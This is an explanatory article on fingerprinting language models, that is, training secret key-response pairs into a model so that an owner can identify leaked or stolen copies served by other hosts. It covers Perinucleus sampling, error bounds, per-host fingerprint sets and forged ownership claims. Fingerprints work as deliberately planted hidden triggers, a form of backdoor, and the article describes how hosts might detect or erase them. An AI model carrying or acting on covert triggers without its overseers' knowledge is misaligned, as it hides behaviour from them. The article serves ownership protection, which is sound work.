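# Scalable Fingerprinting of Language Models: Embedding Many Identifiers to Detect Leaked and Stolen Copies

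## What is a model fingerprint, and who would use one?

A model fingerprint is a secret pair of texts, a key and a response, that a developer trains into a language model to recognise copies of it later. The key looks like something a user might type, and the response is a reply that other models would rarely give to it. To find out whether an online service runs on a copy, the developer sends it the key and checks whether it gives the response. A single match could be luck, but matches on several keys are good evidence that the service uses the fingerprinted model or one derived from it.

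The model owner trained the model and wants to recognise copies of it. A model host has a copy and serves it to users, with or without permission. The owner normally cannot inspect the host's computers, so fingerprinting is designed to work without that access.

### Language models in brief

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. English uses roughly one token per word, but other languages often need more. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a German sentence whose 12 words take up 27 tokens. In the book's example of prediction, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds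 it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. It can also pick the most likely token every time, which makes the replies more or less repeatable.

A model calculates the probabilities using its weights, which are numbers learned during training. There are usually billions of weights, stored in a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or pass it on, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. Some developers publish the file for download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the file private and sell access to the model.

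The file is expensive to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Much of that is spent on pre-training, the first and longest stage, which takes weeks or months and trains the model to predict huge amounts of text.

Supervised fine-tuning comes afterwards and costs far less. The developer trains a finished model further on example inputs paired with the outputs it should produce. For an input x and a desired output y, the training procedure computes the loss, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model currently assigns to y after x. The loss is zero when this probability is 1, and it grows as y becomes less likely. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over all the examples.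 A hospital supplier, for example, might fine-tune a model on medical reports so that it handles them better. Owners use fine-tuning to insert the fingerprint pairs into a model, but a host who later fine-tunes a copy for ordinary reasons may gradually erase them.

Most users have API access. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. Users of a hosted language model send it text and read the reply, but they can't see the weights, which stay on the host's machines. Researchers also call this black-box access, as opposed to white-box access, where the examiner can open the file of weights.

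### The key and the response

A fingerprint is a pair (x, y), where x is a key and y is a response. The owner wants p(y | x) to be high in the marked model and low in every other model. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) is the central work on embedding many fingerprints. Its main experiments use 16-token keys and single-token responses.

The paper's appendix lists a key about "majestic mountains" with two different responses. One is a token picked at random, and the other comes from the paper's own method, Perinucleus sampling, which picks a token that is sensible in context but uncommon. A host who saw the random token in the logs might wonder about it because it looks like a malfunction, whereas the Perinucleus token looks like ordinary writing.

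Suppose an owner chose "So long and thanks for" as a key and "that" as the response. Fine-tuning the model on this pair would raise the probability of "that" from 0.08 to nearly 1. An unmarked model would usually produce "all" or "the", but it would produce "that" about one time in twelve, so one match is weak evidence. If the owner used ten keys with the same odds and the outcomes were independent, an unmarked model would match all ten about once in ninety billion attempts.

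### From training to test

The owner first writes a list of key-response pairs and keeps it secret, because a host who knew the keys could block them. The owner then fine-tunes the finished model to give each response when it receives the matching key. Before releasing the marked copy to a particular host or to the public, the owner checks that the keys produce the right responses and that the model performs as well as before on ordinary tasks.

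Once a host has a copy of the model, the owner no longer controls it. The host may fine-tune the copy on other data, compress it by storing the weights with fewer digits, or add standing instructions before users' prompts. Any of these changes can affect how the model responds to a key.

Later, the owner finds a service that might be running the model. The owner signs up like any other customer, sends n of the keys, and counts how many replies match the list. If at least m replies match, with m fixed in advance, the owner claims the model.

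Methods differ a good deal in m, the number of matches they require as proof. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several, including Instructional Fingerprinting (Xu and colleagues, 2024), which uses eight keys and counts any single match as proof. That rule is safe only if each response is so odd that no unmarked model would ever produce it. Sun and colleagues' own method sends 100 questions and requires more than 22 matches. They estimate that an unmarked model matches on at most 2.95% of the questions, or about three, so requiring more than 22 keeps the risk of a false claim below one in a thousand.

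A match is evidence only that the host's model descends from the fingerprinted one. It does not show how the host got the copy or whether the host had a right to use it, which have to be established from contracts, licences and other records.

Nasery and colleagues trace the technique to 2018 work on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Researchers trained the classifiers to give prearranged wrong labels to a few secret pictures, a hidden behavior called a backdoor, and used those labels as proof of ownership.

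### Embedded fingerprints, intrinsic fingerprints and text watermarks

The pairs described so far are embedded fingerprints, meaning the owner changes the model's weights to add them. Owners usually do this by fine-tuning, though some methods edit a small part of the weights directly.

A model also has traits that nobody put there on purpose, and these can serve as intrinsic fingerprints. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the kinds in use. HuRef, for example, derives a signature from the weights that stays the same when someone reorders them. REEF compares the internal signals that two models produce when they process the same text. LLMmap needs only API access. It sends a small set of questions and identifies the model from how the replies vary. The owner doesn't have to change the model to use these methods, so they work even on models released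 years ago without any mark. However, *From Construction to Injection* (2025) points out that many of them need the weights, which a dishonest host will not supply. Identical copies of a model also share every intrinsic trait, so these traits can show which model a service is running but not whose copy it is, and an owner who wants to tell copies apart has to make them different.

A text watermark marks a model's output rather than the model itself. In the best-known scheme, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the software running the model nudges it towards green tokens as it writes. A person who knows the rule can later count the green tokens in a passage. If there are far more than chance would produce, the passage very probably came from that software. This helps someone who wants to know where an essay or news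 article came from. It is much less useful for finding stolen models, because the nudge normally happens in the software, and a host who has the weights can avoid the watermark by running them with different software.

The boundary between watermarks and fingerprints has become less clear since researchers began training watermarks into model weights. In 2026, Gloaguen and colleagues trained in a green-and-red watermark that appears only when the model discusses a chosen subject, so ordinary questions on that subject can replace secret keys. Sun and colleagues also choose a subject, such as mathematics, but they train the model to build the concluding sentences of its answers on certain patterns of meaning, such as a particular way of relating a calculation to its numerical result. The test looks for these patterns, which can appear in different words and grammatical constructions. They object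 to secret key-response pairs because rewording a query or filtering the replies can break the link between key and response, and because strange queries reveal the test.

*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) criticizes Gloaguen and colleagues for borrowing a watermark designed for judging individual texts. Such a watermark has to be strong enough to detect in one passage. An owner testing a suspect service can combine many replies, so a weaker watermark that does less damage to the writing would be enough.

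Papers on this subject define "fingerprint" differently. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats embedded and intrinsic methods as two branches of model fingerprinting, and Nasery and colleagues also use "fingerprint" for the pairs they embed. Liu and colleagues reserve the word for intrinsic traits, because a real fingerprint is something a person is born with. They classify embedded pairs, including those of Nasery and colleagues, as "model watermarking". Their usage fits the metaphor better, but the broader one is more common.

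### Two ways of sharing a model

Nasery and colleagues consider two situations. In the open one, the owner publishes a single set of weights for anyone to download, under a licence that might allow research but forbid commercial services, or require a fee above a certain number of users. Every download contains the same fingerprints, so the owner can learn from a match that a service runs on the published model, but not which download it started from. The owner can then look into whether the operator is keeping to the licence.

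In the semi-open case, the owner does not publish the model but gives copies to selected hosts, such as a cloud company and a bank, that agree not to share them. The owner can put a different set of fingerprints in each copy. If the model leaks and appears on another service, the fingerprints that respond point to the host whose copy leaked. This use is more demanding than the open one because the owner needs enough fingerprints to give every host a distinct set, and because hosts may compare their copies to find and avoid the fingerprints.

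### What a good scheme has to do

Nasery and colleagues set out six criteria for a fingerprinting scheme:

- Uniqueness: a model without the fingerprint should be very unlikely to give the response when it receives the key.
- Natural keys: the keys should look like text that real users send, so that a host cannot pick them out and refuse to process them.
- Harmlessness: the model should keep its utility, meaning that it does its ordinary work as well as it did before, as measured on benchmarks.
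- Persistence: the fingerprints should still work after a host has fine-tuned the model on other data.
- Collusion resistance: hosts who pool their differently marked copies should not be able to escape identification by doing so.
- Scalability: the owner should be able to put a large number of fingerprints into one model without spoiling it.

Some of these properties conflict. The easiest way to make a pair unique is to use gibberish for both halves, since no other model will have learnt to link those two strings, but a host's filter would catch gibberish first. Persistence and harmlessness can also conflict, because training the model harder on the pairs may help them last but risks disturbing everything else it has learnt.

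Nasery and colleagues added scalability, the number of fingerprints a model can hold, to the criteria for fingerprinting. It was not among the six criteria that Xu and colleagues drew up in 2024, and according to Nasery and colleagues, earlier work had not addressed it at all. Eight or ten fingerprint pairs seemed enough when the aim was to recognise one model once. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 into Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, and report that this is two orders of magnitude more than existing schemes could manage.

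## Why would one model need thousands of fingerprints?

A model's owner has four reasons to want far more than ten fingerprints. First, the owner can send more keys in each test, which makes false accusations rarer without letting more copies escape detection. Second, the owner can replace fingerprints that a host has discovered. Third, each recipient of the model can get a different set. Fourth, the owner may face coalitions, which are groups of recipients who pool their copies to avoid identification. Nasery and colleagues cite false accusations, discovery and coalitions as their reasons for treating scalability as a requirement. Coalitions need a separate theory, but simple arithmetic can explain much of the other three reasons.

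### False accusations and missed copies

An owner who tests a service may wrongly accuse a host whose unrelated model happens to give m matching replies. The owner may also miss a copy if fine-tuning has erased so many fingerprints that fewer than m replies match. Raising m makes false accusations rarer but missed copies more common, while sending more keys can make both errors rarer.

Nasery and colleagues prove a limit on false accusations. For each key, their method produces a shortlist of k sensible but uncommon tokens. The owner picks one of the k at random as the response and keeps the choice secret. If the owner sends n keys and claims the model when at least m replies match, the chance of accusing a given innocent host is at most

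exp(−(2/n)(m − n/k)²)

as long as m is greater than n/k.

The proof starts with a single key. Suppose an innocent model gives the k shortlisted tokens with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₖ. The owner chose each token with probability 1/k, so the chance of a match is (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ)/k. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chance of a match is at most 1/k. This holds for any model built without using the secret choices. A model that always replied with one of the shortlisted tokens would reach the limit. A larger k lowers the limit but brings less likely tokens onto the shortlist.

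The rest follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent random quantities each lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their sum exceeds its expected value by s or more is at most exp(−2s²/n). Here each quantity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and they are independent because the owner made a fresh random choice for every key. An innocent model's expected number of matches is at most n/k, so m matches would exceed it by at least m − n/k. Substituting this for s gives the bound.

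Suppose k is 3 and the owner sends ten keys and requires all ten to match. Then m − n/k is about 6.67, and the bound is about 14 in 100,000. Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but loose. The exact worst case is (1/3)^10, which is 1 in 59,049, or about 1.7 in 100,000.

Requiring all ten fingerprints to match is safe for innocent hosts, but this rule fails once fine-tuning damages the copy. If each fingerprint still works with probability 0.7, independently of the others, all ten will match less than 3% of the time. The table compares this rule with two that require only 60% of the replies to match, again with k = 3.

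| Matches required | Upper bound on false accusation | Exact worst case | Chance of missing a copy in which 70% of fingerprints still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 1.7 in 100,000 | 97% |
| 6 of 10 | 24% | 7.7% | 15% |
| 60 of 100 | 7 in 10 million | 4 in 100 million | about 1% |

A 60% threshold requires six matches out of ten keys or sixty out of a hundred, but the test with a hundred keys is less likely to flag an innocent model and more likely to catch the damaged copy. With more keys, the share of matches tends to be closer to its average, which is at most one third for an innocent model and 70% for the damaged copy, so the threshold separates them more reliably. The last column is less certain than the others because fine-tuning may erase fingerprints in clumps, in which case extra keys would help less. The figures for innocent models don't have this problem because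 they depend only on the owner's random choices.

Error rates that look small for one test may be too high for an owner who screens many services. Suppose the owner checks 10,000 services, of which ten run copies with 70% of their fingerprints intact. Under the six-of-ten rule, the owner would catch eight or nine of the copies but, in the worst case, would also accuse more than 760 innocent hosts. Under the ten-of-ten rule, the owner would probably find none of the copies and would still have about a one in six chance of accusing at least one innocent host.

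To keep the chance of even one false accusation below 1% over 10,000 services, the owner needs an error rate of about one in a million per test. With k = 3 and a threshold of 60%, 98 keys are enough to guarantee this under the bound. Screening ten times as many services would take only about 16 more keys, because the error rate falls exponentially as the number of keys grows. For accuracy alone, then, each test needs about a hundred fingerprints. An owner could use fewer keys overall by sending ten to every service and a hundred new ones only to those that look suspicious, but this also requires spare fingerprints.

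### Ten queries on real models

Most unrelated models should match far less often than the worst case. The shortlisted tokens are uncommon, so a typical model rarely produces any of them, let alone the one the owner picked. Nasery and colleagues checked this with 6 fingerprinted models and 14 unrelated public ones, using several sampling methods, or ways of picking the next token. The method matters because a host can make the sampling more random, which makes a fingerprinted model less likely to give the expected response and an unrelated model more likely to produce uncommon tokens.

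They plotted the results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of marked models that a test catches against the share of unmarked models that it wrongly flags, as the required number of matches changes. About ten queries were enough to separate the two groups well.

This is good evidence that ordinary public models do not give Perinucleus responses by accident. But 14 innocent models are too few to establish a very low error rate. Even if a test cleared all 14, its true rate of false accusations could be as high as 19% at the usual 95% confidence level. The one-in-a-million assurance comes from the proof, but the experiment makes it plausible that an owner can usually manage with far fewer than a hundred keys.

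One reason to embed 24,576 fingerprints is that after an owner uses ten to check a model, those ten may not be usable again. Accuracy is a weaker reason, because if ten queries are enough, it would justify only tens of fingerprints, or at most hundreds.

### Fingerprints that a test uses up

Nasery and colleagues assume the worst case about leakage, which is that once the owner has tested a fingerprint, the host knows it and can disable it. The host might block the key, replace the reply, or fine-tune the copy to give a different response. Each fingerprint then works for only one test, so the owner needs many.

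Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025), who also worked on the paper by Nasery and colleagues, describe a licensing scheme that uses up fingerprints by design in *Training AI to be Loyal*. A host signs an agreement, receives a marked copy, and must get signed permission from a central platform for every query it serves, so that the platform can charge for use. People called provers pose as ordinary users and send secret keys. If the host returns the fingerprint response to a key without having requested permission, it has broken the agreement and must pay a penalty. Verifying the response reveals the key and response to the host, so each pair can be used only once. Checks continue one at a time until the platform proves a violation or the licence expires.

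Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), who have no stake in that scheme, also support the assumption in *iSeal*, where they consider lawsuits. To convince a court, the owner has to present at least one key and its response, and the accused host will see them. Before the owner's next case, the host can share the pair with others who hold stolen copies, and they can train their copies to stop giving the response.

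The assumption is probably too pessimistic for quiet testing. A natural-looking key does not stand out among the many queries a busy service receives. If the owner finds no match and makes no accusation, the host may never learn of the test. But hosts keep logs, so once the owner reveals one key in a dispute, the host can look up the account that sent it and find its other queries. To be safe, the owner should count all the keys from that test as lost, and perhaps those from earlier tests too.

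At ten keys per test, 24,576 fingerprints are enough for 2,457 tests, whereas ten fingerprints would be enough for one. According to Oh and colleagues, earlier techniques reached at most 100 fingerprints, which would be enough for ten tests.

The supply shrinks when the host fine-tunes the copy. If half the fingerprints stop working, the remaining 12,288 would be enough for 1,228 tests if the owner knew which ones they were. The owner doesn't, because the copy is on the host's machines, so every test includes some keys that no longer work. Sending twenty keys and requiring ten matches is too weak a test, because an innocent model could pass it up to 9% of the time. Requiring sixty matches out of a hundred works well when about 70% of the fingerprints survive, but using a hundred keys per test allows only 245 tests. That is enough to check 20 hosts every month for a year, if they all hold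 copies with the same fingerprints and share what they learn.

Frequent checks matter most when a host cheats only some of the time. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) analyse a licensed host that skips the permission step for a fraction α of its queries. The chance of catching the host within n secret probes is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If the host hides 5% of its use, that chance is 40% after 10 probes and 99% after 100. If it hides only 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 probes, and the platform needs 459 to reach 99%.

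These figures are optimistic for the kind of fingerprints that Nasery and colleagues use, because the formula assumes that every fingerprint works and that every correct response is proof. With k = 3, a host that answered a probe with an unrelated model could still match by luck up to a third of the time, so one match could not justify a penalty. The platform would have to wait for several matches, which would take more probes than Cheng and colleagues calculate.

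Xiong and colleagues deal with leaked fingerprints without a large stock of them. They train the model to decode messages that a secret encoder has scrambled. A judge can scramble a new message for each dispute, so learning the old messages should not help a host in the next one. In their tests, the method identified the model every time, across 12 models and more than ten kinds of attack. The identification rate of earlier methods fell to zero when the attacker unlearned the disclosed pairs or altered the replies. The method requires a trusted authority to issue the encoder's key and keep the test messages. A host may also notice scrambled queries more easily than ordinary sentences.

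Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, avoid using a fixed list of queries. Their watermark appears only in a chosen domain, such as French, and the owner combines evidence from as many French queries as needed. In their tests, 1,000 queries were enough to detect the watermark under every change to the model that they tried. Any French question works, so the owner doesn't need to keep individual queries secret. The owner does need to hide the domain and the rule that selects the green tokens, because a host who learned the domain could focus on disrupting the model's French.

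Both methods weaken the argument that an owner needs thousands of pairs, but it still applies to owners who want a simple list of ordinary-looking questions with one-word answers.

### A separate set for each recipient

Suppose an owner has given differently marked copies of a model to 200 hosts and later finds the model on an unknown website. The owner can test each host's set of fingerprints in turn until the model gives the expected responses to one set. With ten keys per set, this could take up to 2,000 queries.

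The proof about innocent models also applies here. A copy given to one host was trained without the responses chosen for the others, so it matches each of those by chance with probability at most 1/k. If k = 3 and all ten responses in a set must match, the chance of blaming a wrong host when checking 200 sets is at most about 0.3%.

Giving the same fingerprints to several hosts can shorten the search. The owner could split the 200 hosts into two groups in eight different ways, so that any two hosts are in different groups at least once, and make ten fingerprints for each group. Each copy would contain the fingerprints for its host's eight groups, which is 80 of the 160 in total. The owner could then send all 160 keys to a suspect copy to find which group its host belongs to in each split, and the eight results together would identify the host.

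Telling honest hosts apart therefore takes at most hundreds of fingerprints. The number rises again when fingerprints leak, because each copy needs replacements for those its host has discovered. It rises much further if hosts compare their copies.

### Owners who cheat

The safeguards so far protect innocent hosts only if the owner is honest. The 1/k chance of a match per key assumes the owner chose the responses at random, in advance. A dishonest owner could first query a rival's service, record the replies, and present them as fingerprints, all of which would match.

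Requiring owners to register their fingerprints early prevents some false ownership claims, but not all. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the fingerprint list without revealing them, and a timestamp proves when it appeared. A list older than a rival's model cannot have been copied from it. However, *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that false claims are still possible for image classifiers. Slight changes to a picture can make a classifier give the wrong label, and a picture that fools one classifier often fools others trained for the same task. A dishonest accuser can register such pictures and later use them to claim models that did not exist at the time. The attack succeeded against all five ownership schemes tested and also worked on Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image service.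 *FIT-Print* (2025) defines the same attack in three steps: generate a fingerprint that transfers to other models, register it with a timestamp, and later claim an independently trained model.

The accuser in these attacks can choose both the question and the expected answer. Russinovich and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, remove the choice of answer by using a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without computing it. The owner writes a set of questions and a list of 256 possible responses. For each question, the owner hashes the question together with the full set of questions and the full list of responses. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, determines the response, and the owner trains the model to give that response to the question.

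The questions form a chain because every question goes into every hash, so changing one word in any question reassigns the responses to all of them. An accuser therefore can't adjust a question until other models give the assigned response, since each adjustment changes that response. To make a claim, the owner discloses the questions and the list, and anyone can repeat the hashing and put the questions to the suspect model. Two correct responses from a chain of ten count as proof, because some of the ten may fail. When Sun and colleagues rebuilt the method with ten questions, their marked models gave the assigned response to between seven and nine of them even before anyone had altered the models, while the unmarked models gave it to none.

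A threshold of two seems too low to prevent false accusations, although Russinovich and Salem argue that an accuser could not in practice find several chained questions to which an innocent model happens to give the assigned responses. An accuser could write ten easy questions, put an innocent model's usual answers somewhere on the list of 256, and compute the hashes. Each assigned response would match the usual answer one time in 256, so at least two of the ten would match about once in 1,500 attempts. After a failure, the accuser could change an unused entry on the list and try again without querying the model. An ordinary computer can make 1,500 attempts in well under a second. A timestamp would force the accuser to search before the target model existed, but the accuser could still guess many of its answers, because different language models often answer easy questions the same way.

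The number of lists an accuser would have to try rises quickly with the number of matches required. It is about 600 trillion for seven matches out of ten and about 10²⁴ for ten out of ten. But a stricter threshold also makes it easier for a real copy to escape detection after fine-tuning. The solution is again to use more fingerprints, which protects against both false accusations and missed copies.

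A separate rule covers cases in which two parties both have a valid chain. This can happen honestly, when one developer publishes a model and another fine-tunes it, adds new fingerprints and publishes the result. Russinovich and Salem would have each party present its own published model. Only the original developer's fingerprints will appear in both models.

Nasery and colleagues point out that Perinucleus fingerprints can use the same method. The owner picks each response from the k shortlisted tokens using a hash of the keys instead of a private random choice. A judge with the keys and the unmarked model that produced the shortlists could repeat the calculation. An honest owner loses nothing, because a good hash function's output is as unpredictable as a random choice.

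However, the small value of k makes deliberate forgery easier. With k = 3, there are only 59,049 ways to assign responses to ten keys, so an accuser who found ten keys for which an innocent model's replies were all on the shortlists could soon find a list that matched. Requiring sixty matches out of a hundred is very safe against accidental matches, but a forger would need only about 23 million attempts in the worst case. To raise that to about 10²⁴ attempts while still requiring only 60% of the fingerprints to match, the owner would need about 355 fingerprints in a chain. A public claim would reveal all 355, so a stock of 24,576 would be enough for 69 such claims.

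## How are responses chosen so that thousands of fingerprints fit?

A large set of fingerprints is useful only if the model can hold it and still perform well on ordinary tasks. Before 2025, the two main designs for key-response pairs used either gibberish or ordinary sentences as keys. Gibberish keys did little damage to the model but were easy for a host to filter out. Ordinary sentences blended in with real queries, but Nasery and colleagues found that the model got markedly worse once it held more than 256 of these fingerprints. Their solution keeps the ordinary keys and changes how the owner chooses the responses.

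### Gibberish keys and ordinary keys

In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) made each key by mixing characters from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens from the model's vocabulary, then adding the word "FINGERPRINT". In most of their experiments, all ten keys share one response, the Japanese word for hedgehog. Users never type anything like these keys, so changing how the model responds to them has little effect on its other replies.

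A host can find such keys by measuring perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of L tokens, it is exp(−(1/L) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the model's probability for the i-th token given the preceding ones. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token is the same as for a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that the keys of Chain & Hash, the method by Russinovich and Salem, have a perplexity of 1,048 when they are gibberish and 86 when they are natural questions. A host could refuse the highest-perplexity queries, but a general-purpose service also has to accept odd inputs such as web addresses and encoded data.

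Gloaguen and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-5 mini, as the filter. It detected both the keys and the responses of Instructional Fingerprinting, and the researchers concluded that fingerprints must be natural text to avoid detection. Another weakness is that all ten fingerprints share one response. When Russinovich and Salem generated 10,000 texts from a model fingerprinted this way, without a prompt, the response appeared three times. A host who noticed the word could block it and disable all ten fingerprints.

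Chain & Hash pairs natural questions with everyday replies such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". Nasery and colleagues tested a simplified version, which pairs each English sentence with a token drawn at random from the model's whole vocabulary. This version failed after 256 fingerprints.

That limit may be too strict for the original method. Llama-3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a token drawn at random has an average probability of about 1 in 128,000. Russinovich and Salem measured a probability of about 1 in 2,000 for their own responses to natural questions on Llama-3-8B before any fingerprint training. If very unlikely responses cause the damage, as Nasery and colleagues argue, everyday replies should cause less.

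### Making the keys

To make a key, Nasery and colleagues have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta trained to follow instructions, write a sentence from a common word at a low temperature. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, the four continuations of "So long and thanks for" have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, so the most likely continuation is sampled more often. At a temperature of 1,000, all four are almost exactly 0.25.

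A low temperature therefore gives fluent sentences, but it also makes the model repeat itself. Different starting words help to keep the keys distinct.

Nasery and colleagues generated keys at temperatures from 0.5 to 1,000 to see whether keys between fluent text and random tokens would do less damage to the model. At each temperature, they trained 1,024 keys into Llama-3.1-8B, with random tokens as responses. Keys made of random tokens did the least damage, fluent sentences did more, and half-garbled keys did the most. A slightly odd sentence is therefore a poor compromise, because it is easier to spot than a normal one and damages the model more.

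*From Construction to Injection* tries another compromise by using keys that mix words from several languages. The researchers selected the mixtures with the lowest perplexity, which gave them keys with perplexity close to that of ordinary queries. They also found that when a natural-language key appeared at the end of a longer sentence, the model gave the fingerprint response about 60% of the time. A user could therefore trigger a fingerprint by accident, which is another reason to choose a response that would not look like a malfunction.

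### Why unlikely responses do damage

Nasery and colleagues suspected that the main problem was the responses rather than the sentences. A model uses the same weights for all text, so training it to give an absurd reply to an ordinary sentence is likely to affect its replies to similar sentences too. Gibberish keys avoid this because they resemble nothing that users send.

The less likely the response was at the start, the larger the change has to be. If its initial probability after the key is p, training has to multiply its odds, p/(1−p), by more than (1−p)/p to make it more likely than all other tokens combined. This factor is about 70 for a response with a probability of 0.014, the average under Nasery and colleagues' method, and about a million for a response with a probability of one in a million. Language models score tokens on a logarithmic scale, on which these increases are about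 4.3 and 13.8.

A direct comparison supports the explanation. Nasery and colleagues used plain fine-tuning to train 1,024 fingerprints with English keys into Llama-3.1-8B, then measured the model's utility on OpenLLM, a set of standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model scored 43.5 with random responses and 58.0 with responses from their method. Adding training measures that protect the model's other abilities raised both scores, but a gap of about five points remained.

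Research on a different question supports the same conclusion. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one strange text at a time and checked whether its last word spread to other subjects. After learning a text that linked joy with the color vermilion, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Across 1,320 texts, the word's probability before training predicted how much it would spread. Words with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 spread widely, while more likely words hardly spread. The pattern held in three families of models, including Llama.

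A random token usually falls far below that threshold, and 0.014 is well above it. But Sun, Aksitov and colleagues taught the models only one or two texts at a time and measured stray words rather than test scores. Their results explain why a single absurd response could disturb a model, but don't show how much damage thousands of sensible ones would do together.

Even gibberish keys can harm a model if the response is hard to learn. When Xu and colleagues taught a model their fingerprint pairs by updating all its weights, its benchmark scores fell. The loss at the start of training was often above 3, which corresponds to a probability below 5% per token. They then placed the same kind of gibberish inside a normal-looking conversation in which the user asks the assistant to decrypt a message. The starting loss fell to about 1, a probability of roughly 37% per token, and the fingerprints did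 less harm and lasted better. This is consistent with hard-to-learn responses causing the harm, although the conversation format changed more than the response's probability.

Studying forgetting more generally, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that how much a model forgets during fine-tuning depends on how far its outputs on the new task move from its original ones. In one experiment, they trained a small image classifier to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so they could choose among many sets of correct labels. The classifier forgot least when they chose the labels closest to its original outputs. A fingerprint owner can also choose among many responses, because any response will do as long as other models rarely give it.

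The relationship is weaker in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the size of the shift and the loss of other abilities, and a larger shift did not always mean more forgetting.

These two studies also measure the shift with KL divergence, which is poorly suited to fingerprints. It is the average of log(p₀/p₁) over the original model's outputs, where p₀ and p₁ are an output's probabilities before and after training. If training raises a response's probability to 99%, the divergence is at least 4.5 for a response that started at 1.4% and at least 4.6 for one that started at one in a million. The measure barely distinguishes a sensible response from an absurd one, so the work on stray words is better evidence for Nasery and colleagues' explanation.

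### Perinucleus sampling

Perinucleus sampling picks a response from just outside the model's most likely tokens. The name comes from biology, where the perinucleus is the region just outside the nucleus of a cell. The owner runs the unmarked model on a key and then follows four steps:

1. Rank all possible next tokens from most to least likely.
2. Add up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches a threshold t. The tokens counted so far form the nucleus.
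3. Put the next k tokens on a shortlist. The number k is called the width.
4. Pick one token from the shortlist at random, with equal chances, and use it as the response.

The table shows how this works for an invented set of probabilities, with t = 0.8 and k = 3.

| Rank of token | Probability | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | In the nucleus |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | In the nucleus |
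| 3 | 0.12 | 0.77 | In the nucleus |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.83 | In the nucleus |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.87 | On the shortlist |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.90 | On the shortlist |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.92 | On the shortlist |
| 8 and below | 0.08 in total | 1.00 | Not used |

The probabilities of the first three tokens add up to only 0.77, so the fourth also belongs to the nucleus. The owner then picks the fifth, sixth or seventh token at random, with equal probability, and fine-tunes the model until that token is its most likely reply to the key. An unmarked copy of the same model would give the chosen token about 3% of the time on average.

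Nasery and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "What is the official language of Germany?" The model's likely answer is "German", and the Perinucleus response is "Deutsch", which might mildly surprise a user but is still correct.

Holtzman and colleagues (2020) introduced the nucleus and proposed sampling only from it, to keep very unlikely tokens out of generated text. Many services now do this. If a host ran an unmarked copy of the owner's model with a cut-off of 0.8 and no other changes, the copy would never produce a Perinucleus response chosen with t = 0.8. Hosts often use a higher cut-off, such as 0.95, which makes some of these responses possible.

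### Setting the threshold and the width

The threshold t determines how far down the ranking the shortlist begins. If t were 0.5 in the example, the nucleus would contain only the first two tokens, and the shortlist would have probabilities of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.04. It would be easier to train the model to produce these tokens, but an unmarked copy would produce the chosen token about 7% of the time instead of 3%. Raising t makes accidental matches rarer but moves the shortlist towards the very unlikely tokens that damage the model.

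Nasery and colleagues trained 1,024 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B at different thresholds t, with k fixed at 3. The model's utility stayed fairly level until t passed 0.9, then fell sharply. They chose t = 0.8, which leaves some margin.

With the threshold t set to 0.8, the tokens outside the nucleus have a combined probability of at most 0.2, so no single response can exceed that. Most are far below it, with an average of 0.014. A response's probability varies from key to key. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.97, the others share 0.03. If it divides its probability evenly among 1,000 tokens, every possible response has a probability of 0.001. Some responses can therefore be much harder to train in than others, even with the same threshold.

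A larger width k lowers the 1/k limit on accidental matches, but it also lets less likely tokens onto the shortlist. Nasery and colleagues varied k with t fixed at 0.8, again with 1,024 fingerprints. They report that scores stay flat up to a width of about 10 and then fall sharply, but elsewhere they write that widths below 100 cause no large loss.

The main experiments use k = 3, which looks more cautious than necessary. Raising k to 10 would cut the worst-case rate of false accusations under the six-of-ten rule from 7.7% to about 0.015%. The sweep suggests that this change would barely reduce the model's performance at 1,024 fingerprints. This is less certain at 24,576, where losses too small to notice in the sweep could add up.

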